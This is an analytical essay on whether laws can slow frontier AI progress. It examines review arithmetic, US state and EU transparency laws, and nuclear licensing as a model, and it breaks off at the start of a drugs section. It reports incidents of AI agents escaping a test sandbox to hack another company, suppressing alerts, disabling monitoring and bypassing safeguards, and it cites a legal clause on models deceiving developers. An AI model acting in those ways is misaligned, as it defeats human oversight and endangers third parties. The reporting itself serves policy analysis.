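# Regulatory designs strong enough to slow frontier AI progress

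## What it takes for a law to slow frontier AI

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Building one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms that do it. Current laws for these firms mostly require them to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept audits. A firm can meet all these requirements without slowing the improvement of its models.

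A law to slow frontier AI would have to work on companies that had not volunteered to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed even this voluntary slowdown.

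The pace of frontier AI is the rate at which the best available capability rises. The research group Epoch AI tracks it with a Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests into one scale. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the rise in the best score at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This pace is separate from when the public gets a particular model, so a government could keep every new model off the market for a year without changing the pace.

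The tests below measure a regulatory design by its effect on the pace of frontier AI progress. They do not cover whether AI should be slowed, so a design that passes all of them may still be a bad idea.

### From data to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) whenever it makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

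Post-training refines the base model. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs. The method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves, until the model meets their specification. Pre-training once took about 99 percent of the computing budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent and expected its share to grow.

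A developer can then deploy the model to customers, to its own staff, or to staff first and customers later. Staff can use the model without a release, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about this internal use.

The most detailed outside look so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to The Indian Express, METR found three unreleased models there, which had finished training in July, in August–September and in September–October. Anthropic was therefore finishing a run every month or two. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had expected each capable company to make a frontier run once or twice a year. The two figures may not count the same thing, since a developer can keep training an existing base model instead of training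 a new one.

### What drives progress

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10^25 operations, ten thousand times that of GPT-2. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020.

Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5× a year since 2023, which multiply to a little over 5× a year. The money comes from investors and, increasingly, from customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

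Frontier developers are approaching physical limits on their growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5× a year, so the leading developers can outgrow the supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* expects this to work for a few years at most, after which their growth would follow total production more closely. Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

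Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises with better training methods and better data, but the rate is poorly known. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a range of 1× to 50×. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which has the highest estimate, measures how fast developers reduce the compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached.

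The spread is that wide because the methods are crude. One method measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls from model to model. With only a handful of models on each trend line, it has occasionally produced figures such as 30,000× a year. Another fits a statistical model to many systems at once, but it may falsely assume that all companies have equally good methods at any moment, which could throw the estimate off by as much as a factor of nine. Neither method fully captures gains from post-training. Epoch AI still defends "several times per year" because different approaches all give estimates in that range.

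Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency. Training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows somewhere between 2× and 50×, so effective compute grows between 10× and 250× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 10× as a conservative figure.

Progress also depends on the few researchers who can move the frontier, and AI now does part of their work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR tried to measure the effect on a whole company. Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR's researchers guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent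 of the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that they are confident faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and that they also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

There are good reasons to treat the 1.9 as a rough estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own caveats, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the years before may have been unusually slow. When METR included every developer's models in the calculation, the figure dropped to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its evaluators found most informative,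 as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top. It seems fairly safe to conclude that AI speeds up the research, but the size of the speedup is uncertain by a factor of two or so.

### The designs and the tests

Legislators and researchers have proposed rules that act on nearly every one of these stages and inputs:

- Release approval obliges a developer to get permission before it offers a finished model to others.
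- A training permit obliges a developer to get permission before it starts a particular training run.
- A licence is a continuing permission to carry on an activity, which the regulator can condition, suspend or withdraw.
- A ceiling forbids training runs above a stated amount of compute, or models above a stated capability.
- Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause, whether or not it was careless.
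- A tax raises the price of compute, and a limit on data centres restricts how much of it anyone can install.
- A stop power lets an official order a developer to halt training or withdraw a model.

Governments can combine these designs or phase them in. Belfield sketches a path in which companies first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe), and eventually need the regulator's approval.

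Four questions apply to all of them.

1. Does the rule reach training and internal use, or only release?
2. Does it restrict an input that developers cannot replace?
3. Does it lower the rate of progress, or cause a one-off delay?
4. Does it cover everyone able to reach the frontier?

### Training and internal use

A law that restricts only the release of a model still lets its developer use it to write code, run experiments and help design the next one. Such a law also misses the unreleased models, where the acceleration is showing up. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one can argue from public models alone that progress has kept to its old rate apart from a single jump, but that this argument fails once unreleased models are included.

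Release rules do have an indirect effect, because sales pay for chips. A company that waits a long time for permission to sell has less to spend on its next training run, unless investors cover the gap. The size of the effect depends on the length of the wait and the patience of the investors. Companies growing as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic have had little trouble raising money.

It is also much easier to police the training of a model than its use. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Once the model exists, the company can copy it, and no outsider can be sure that every copy is gone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to keep the option of a halt, but the point also applies to much milder rules, because it is far harder for an inspector to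 establish that a company is not using a finished model for research than that a huge training run never began.

### Inputs that developers can replace

Compute is the obvious thing to restrict because chips are physical and expensive, and Belfield counts only one to three companies in the world at many steps of their supply chain. But restricting compute slows progress only to the extent that developers cannot make up the loss with better methods.

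*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some reason to think that efficiency gains cannot make up for a limit on compute. Its experiments compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. If most measured efficiency gains are of this kind, developers have been getting them because they kept scaling up, and a law that stopped compute from growing would also hold back much of the efficiency growth. This evidence is limited because the experiments stop at 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23.

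Other evidence suggests substitution. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. This is consistent with METR's finding that faster compute growth did not drive Anthropic's acceleration. But AI research assistants and the experiments they propose also run on chips. The effect of a compute cap therefore depends heavily on whether the law limits the compute in any single training run or all of a developer's compute. A developer might get around the first limit by spending more on research, but find the second much harder to avoid.

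Developers can also move compute from one stage to another. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained its advantage from reinforcement learning and from "thinking" longer each time someone used it. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in programming and mathematics while almost certainly falling below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill of that year. They add that it is unclear whether training compute should include the operations used to generate artificial training data or those wasted on a failed run.

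A rule can also fail this test if developers can comply without changing their plans much. A twelve-month cap on training runs would change nothing if runs longer than nine months are not worthwhile. A tax that developers can cover out of growing revenue would change little.

### The arithmetic of a review

Several designs make a developer wait while officials examine a model or a plan. How much the wait slows progress depends on what the developer is allowed to do in the meantime.

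If each development cycle takes T months and raises capability by G, the pace of progress is G/T. A six-month cycle that adds 7 points on Epoch's index gives the present pace of 14 points a year.

A review of d months slows the pace only if the developer must wait for it to end before starting the next cycle. Each gain then takes T + d months, and the pace falls to G/(T + d). With a three-month review, the developer gains 7 points every nine months, or about 9.3 points a year, which is a third less than without the review. If the developer may start the next cycle during the review, it still finishes a model every six months. The public gets each model three months late, but the pace does not change.

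The table gives the month in which each model comes out, counting from the start of work on the first.

| Model | No review | Next cycle overlaps the review | Next cycle waits for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 27 |
| 4 | 24 | 27 | 36 |

If developers can start the next cycle during the three-month delay, every model arrives three months late, but the delay doesn't grow. It grows by three months with each model when the next cycle has to wait, reaching twelve months by the fourth model.

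A sequential review that adds d months to a development cycle of T months slows development by a fraction d/(T + d), so the same review has a larger effect when cycles are short. A three-month review would slow a developer with a 12-month cycle by a fifth and one with a two-month cycle by three-fifths.

The slowdown then depends heavily on what the law counts as starting the next cycle. If the developer can do *a* months of that cycle's work during the review, such as preparing data or running small experiments, the pace is G/(T + d − a). In the example, one month of such work reduces the loss of pace from a third to a quarter.

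All of this assumes that the gain per cycle stays the same, but it might rise. While the developer waits, new chips arrive and its researchers have new ideas, so the next run may achieve more. If the gain per cycle rose by half, from 7 points to 10.5, the three-month review would not slow the pace at all. The one-third slowdown is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Gains that come from using the last model to build the next one are harder to make up, provided that the rule also bars internal use during the review. Otherwise, the developer can use the new model for research while officials examine it.

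Like the overlapping review, a pause of fixed length delays later progress by at most the length of the pause, and by less if chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime. The same is true of a licence that takes a year to obtain the first time and never interrupts work again.

### Rivals outside the rule

The pace of frontier AI is how fast the best model anywhere improves, so a rule that slows one company slows the frontier only until another company overtakes it.

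Suppose the sequential review slows the leader to 9.3 points a year, while a rival beyond the law's reach starts six months, or 7 points, behind and keeps improving by 14 points a year. The rival catches up after eighteen months. From then on, the frontier again advances by 14 points a year and reaches each level six months later than it would have without the law. The law's lasting effect is therefore a one-time delay equal to the rival's original lag.

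A six-month lag is realistic in at least one field. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. This example may exaggerate how well such a rival would do alone. Some followers keep up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, because it needs a stronger model to copy. A follower that relies on it would therefore slow down when the leader did.

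The number of possible rivals also grows with time. Each gain in efficiency lowers the compute needed for a given capability, and Barnett warns that better techniques for spreading one training run across many small sites would let developers avoid the large data centres that inspectors can find. A law that covers every capable developer in its first year may miss some two years later. A national law can do little about developers abroad unless their governments adopt something similar, and Barnett argues that almost any sustained restraint would require states to verify one another's compliance.

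## Transparency laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws written for frontier developers. The state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. The EU also requires them to reduce the risks of their most advanced models, and since August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market.

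### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York and Illinois later followed it closely.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to post-training. The count excludes the compute a model uses for reasoning at run time, and the definition doesn't mention failed training runs or synthetic training data.

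Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with billions in investment but little revenue would be exempt from them.

The Act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

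A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing this risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of internal use.

The developer decides what its framework commits it to. The framework must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", but no official approves them and the Act sets no minimum. A company could comply by accurately describing a threshold so high that none of its models will reach it for years. It can also change a threshold it is about to cross. It then has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, and the Act does not require it to wait before relying on the change.

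Every frontier developer must publish a short report on a new model before or at release, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Release means making the model available to third parties, so a model used only inside the company needs no such report. Large developers must, however, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

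Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers harm that has already happened, such as a death after a model is stolen. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

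This definition may not cover the best-known incident of 2026. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Because there were no known deaths or injuries, a duty to report the incident would probably depend on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI and what behavior OpenAI had designed the test to provoke.

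A developer may also keep training and using a model after reporting that it is dangerous, unless the developer's own framework promises a pause. If a developer discovers, for example, that a model has been disabling its monitoring in everyday use and that this has materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, it has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the Act gives the office no power to order a halt.

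The Act forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors about a catastrophic danger or a violation. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which excludes many of the researchers who build the models. California's general whistleblower law still covers those researchers when they report violations. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

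The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The Act allows a judge to issue an injunction to protect an employee from retaliation, but it does not provide for one to stop a model.

### The later state laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) highlights the act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may matter more than the deadline, since it could tighten the details without a new vote in the legislature.

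An amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also replaced New York's compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test.

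Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, with the same $1 million and $3 million limits and a 72-hour deadline. It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid based on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

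The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and its own framework. A developer with a weak framework can therefore pass, and the audit provisions don't require a developer to stop work if it fails.

Another Illinois provision in substance creates a register of large developers, although it resembles a licence. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its main owners, and the Act sets no safety standard that the developer must meet before filing. An earlier Illinois Senate version of the bill set the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day.

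California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 has the state designate independent organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". An early draft encouraged developers to volunteer by having courts presume that the developer of a model certified by one of these organisations had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature's summary of the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not include that presumption.

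AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers, and they must meet independence standards, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The official summary lists duties for auditors but no requirement that developers hire one.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers these providers must address: cyberattacks, models that escape control, harmful manipulation, violations of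 fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

The duty to mitigate lets European officials object that a developer has done too little about its risks, even if it has described them accurately. The state laws do not provide grounds for this objection.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which gives developers one way to show compliance. Signatories commit to developing, selling or using a model only if it meets criteria for acceptable systemic risk. They set these criteria themselves, though the Commission's AI Office can dispute them. This commitment is closer to a rule about training than anything in the state laws.

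Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission says it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

The Commission began with two sets of formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates to 29 August. One set covered the safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content. A company that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can go on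 to evaluate the model.

In September a Commission spokesperson told developers it was high time to get their most advanced models under control, and the Commission was building its own secure test environments. In late November it was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As far as public reports show, it had not yet fined a frontier developer or restricted a frontier model.

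### The duties against the four tests

The table applies the four tests to each duty. The first five duties are California's, and the other states have close equivalents of most of them.

| Duty | Does it reach training or internal use? | Does it restrict an input? | Could it lower the rate of progress? | Whom does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Yes | No | Only if the developer promises to wait | Large developers |
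| Publish a report with each release | No | No | No, the report can appear on release day | All frontier developers |
| Summarise the risks of internal use | Internal use | No | No | Large developers |
| Report critical incidents | Yes | No | No, work can continue | All frontier developers |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Only through what others do with the warning | All frontier developers |
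| File a disclosure statement (Illinois) | Yes | No | No, the Act sets no safety standard for filing | Large developers |
| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois) | Internal use, through the framework | No | No, work continues during the audit | Large developers |
| Mitigate systemic risk (EU) | Partly | No | Possibly, if officials demand slow or costly safeguards | Developers that supply the EU market |
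| Obey a market restriction (EU) | No | Only money, through lost sales | Slightly, unless investors cover the loss | Developers that supply the EU market |

None of these duties limits chips, compute or data. The state duties also add no delay to the development cycle in the earlier calculation, because a developer never has to wait for an official before starting its next model.

The audits and summaries are also infrequent relative to the pace of training. Anthropic finishes a training run every month or two, so an annual audit would cover six to twelve runs after they had finished, and a quarterly summary might describe a model the company had already replaced.

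The EU's duty to mitigate is the most likely to become a binding rule. Progress would slow if the AI Office required safeguards that took months to build and that a developer had to finish before training its next model. The office has not publicly demanded this so far. A market restriction would have less effect, because a developer in California could withdraw its model from Europe and keep using it for research at home.

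### Penalties compared with revenue

The table compares the maximum penalties with $40 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's annualised revenue in August 2026 on You and Bye's estimate.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of yearly revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
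| European Union | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |

The European figure is somewhat too high because the fine depends on a full year's turnover, and OpenAI's revenue was lower earlier in the year. The state penalties apply per violation, but California would need to prove 1,200 violations, each carrying the maximum penalty, to match one maximum European fine.

A better comparison is between the fine and what a developer gains by ignoring a commitment. Suppose a new model raises revenue by 1 percent, or $400 million a year. Releasing it a day earlier is worth about $1.1 million, slightly more than California's maximum fine. A company that skipped a promised month of testing would gain roughly $33 million in sales and risk a $1 million fine for that violation. The extra sales would cover the maximum EU fine only if the model came out three years early.

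Exclusion from the European market could cost a developer more than the fine. A developer that earned a tenth of its $40 billion annual revenue there would lose $4 billion a year. Any deterrent effect of the state laws must come mostly from sources other than their penalties, such as embarrassment, wary customers or lawsuits under other laws.

### Indirect effects

Disclosure might still slow developers later by making their published promises enforceable. A company can normally abandon a promise on its website, but SB 53 penalizes it for breaking a promise in its framework and, separately, for misleading the public about the framework. If a company's framework commits it to stop training at some level of capability and it continues, the attorney general can sue.

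Audits would make it easier for an injured person to prove a case against a developer. Illinois auditors must describe any material departure from the rules, and the developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. An earlier version of the Illinois bill gave private citizens no right to sue over violations, but an injured person suing under ordinary law might still obtain an audit report through the court and use it to show that the company knew of a problem.

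Incident reports could also lead to stricter laws. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model and developer. Illinois officials will have a similar duty from 2029, which includes recommending changes to the law itself.

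The first of these mechanisms has a weakness. The laws penalise companies for breaking their promises but don't require the promises to be strong, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less, for example only to "consider appropriate measures", which is a very hard commitment to break.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the state does not appear to have collected a penalty under it. The state's main enforcement action so far is a lawsuit that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it surrender profits from the practices he considers risky, neither of which is a remedy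 under SB 53.

The lawsuit gives the evidence argument some support. The Associated Press reports that Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But he also complained that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" left the full extent of its violations unknown. His office had served a subpoena weeks earlier to get more information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state would have had less need for the subpoena if SB 53 had already given it a clear view of what happens inside frontier developers.

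OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it had published. The reply has some merit, because if the most forthcoming company gets sued first, others will volunteer less information. That is a reason to make disclosure compulsory, though it doesn't mean that disclosure would slow frontier AI progress.

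Florida's attorney general has gone further, asking a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would apply directly to training and would come from a judge rather than a disclosure law. The same article describes a pause in training that OpenAI itself chose to make after an agent bypassed several safeguards.

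News of incidents has influenced politics faster than development. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general cited the incidents when they urged Congress to regulate large developers. California's governor ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack publicly, so it is hard to tell how much a confidential report to a state office would have added. So far the evidence for an indirect slowdown is weak, though it covers less than a year of SB 53 and none of the Illinois audits.

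Defenders can answer that these laws were never meant to slow development. SB 53's findings state that the California Legislature intended "to create more transparency", and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. The findings present incident reports as a way for government to monitor risks and respond, and accept that future models from smaller companies may require more legislation. A law with this purpose can succeed without slowing development, but it would fail if officials learned little that they wouldn't have learned anyway. Outsiders will have trouble judging that even after the first official summaries in January 2027, because the state must anonymise and combine the incidents before reporting them.

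## Licensing of reactors, drugs and aircraft as models for AI

None of the laws above makes a developer wait for permission. American companies have needed permission for decades to build a reactor, sell a new drug or put an airliner into service. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses these three systems to illustrate how government approval of frontier AI could work. In each system, the burden is on the company to prove that its product is safe. Yet reactor building nearly stopped and the flow of new drugs fell by more than half, while new airliners kept arriving. Whether a licence slows an industry seems to depend mostly on how the licence works.

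### Reactors

A company that wants to run a commercial reactor needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build the plant and a licence to fuel and operate it. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for both at once. The company submits a design and a safety analysis, and NRC engineers question the company until they are satisfied that the plant would adequately protect the public. They also study the environmental effects, a committee of outside experts gives advice, and the NRC holds a hearing. The company pays for the reviewers' time by the hour.

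According to President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Of the reactors authorised since then, only two have entered commercial operation. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose owners applied for a licence in 2008, received it in 2012 and started the reactors in 2023 and 2024. The owners spent more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate.

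In the order, Trump blames the NRC. He says its hourly fees reward slow reviews and its safety models are based on the assumption that any dose of radiation is harmful. The engineer Jack Devanney sharpens this argument in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). NRC rules require plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Devanney argues that if a cheaper design leaves a plant with money to spare, another safety measure becomes reasonable, so regulation absorbs the savings and nuclear power can never undercut its rivals.

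Weaker demand and higher interest rates could also explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year until the oil crisis of 1973 and then grew less than half as fast, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. Interest rates also rose steeply, which badly hurts a project that takes a decade to earn anything. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and the last of those orders came in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island. The timing doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, though, because the rules had been tightening since the start of the 1970s, often while plants were half built.

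Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues tried to separate the causes of rising costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), which breaks the cost of American plants into components. "Soft" costs such as the supervision of workers made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some of the extra supervision may have been a response to NRC inspections, so the figures don't fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016) that they became cheaper to build there over time.

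Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC licensed fourteen large reactors. Companies finished the two at Vogtle, abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never began the other ten, even though they had permission to build them. My best reading of the dispute is that regulation probably raised the cost of building a reactor considerably, while the wait for a permit did much less damage.

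The 2025 order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and enforces the deadline by capping the hourly fees the agency can collect. It also tells the NRC to cut staff, rewrite its regulations and set a high threshold for requiring design changes after construction begins.

Reviews have since been quick. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The review took 18 months instead of the planned 27 (World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*). In September the NRC approved a small reactor at Clinch River for the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), after a review that took 14 months instead of the planned 18 (World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026)). In November it approved four small reactors at a Dow chemical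 site in Texas, on an 18-month schedule (World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026)).

It is hard to say how much of this the order achieved. The Kemmerer review began a year before Trump signed it, and was the seventh recent review of an advanced design to finish on or ahead of schedule, according to an NRC official cited in Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026). The chief executive of X-energy, which designed the Texas reactors, gave part of the credit to reforms that Congress had required over the past six years. There is some evidence that the order helped. Only two months after it, the NRC brought forward its Kemmerer target from August 2026 to the end of 2025, though it missed the new target by three months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. Most of the new rules can't have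 contributed yet. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the broad overhaul of reactor licensing was still a proposal in September, and the NRC's chairman said that the work would outlast the order's deadline of November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

Faster permitting has not yet sped up the industry. Dow has not decided whether to build and may make a preliminary investment decision in 2027. TVA has not announced a construction date and is still negotiating over who will share the cost. It expects to sell power from December 2033, according to BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor*. If it does, the 14-month review will have taken about a seventh of the time from the start of the review to the first sale of power, and the four months the NRC saved will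 have shortened the project by about 4 percent.

### New drugs

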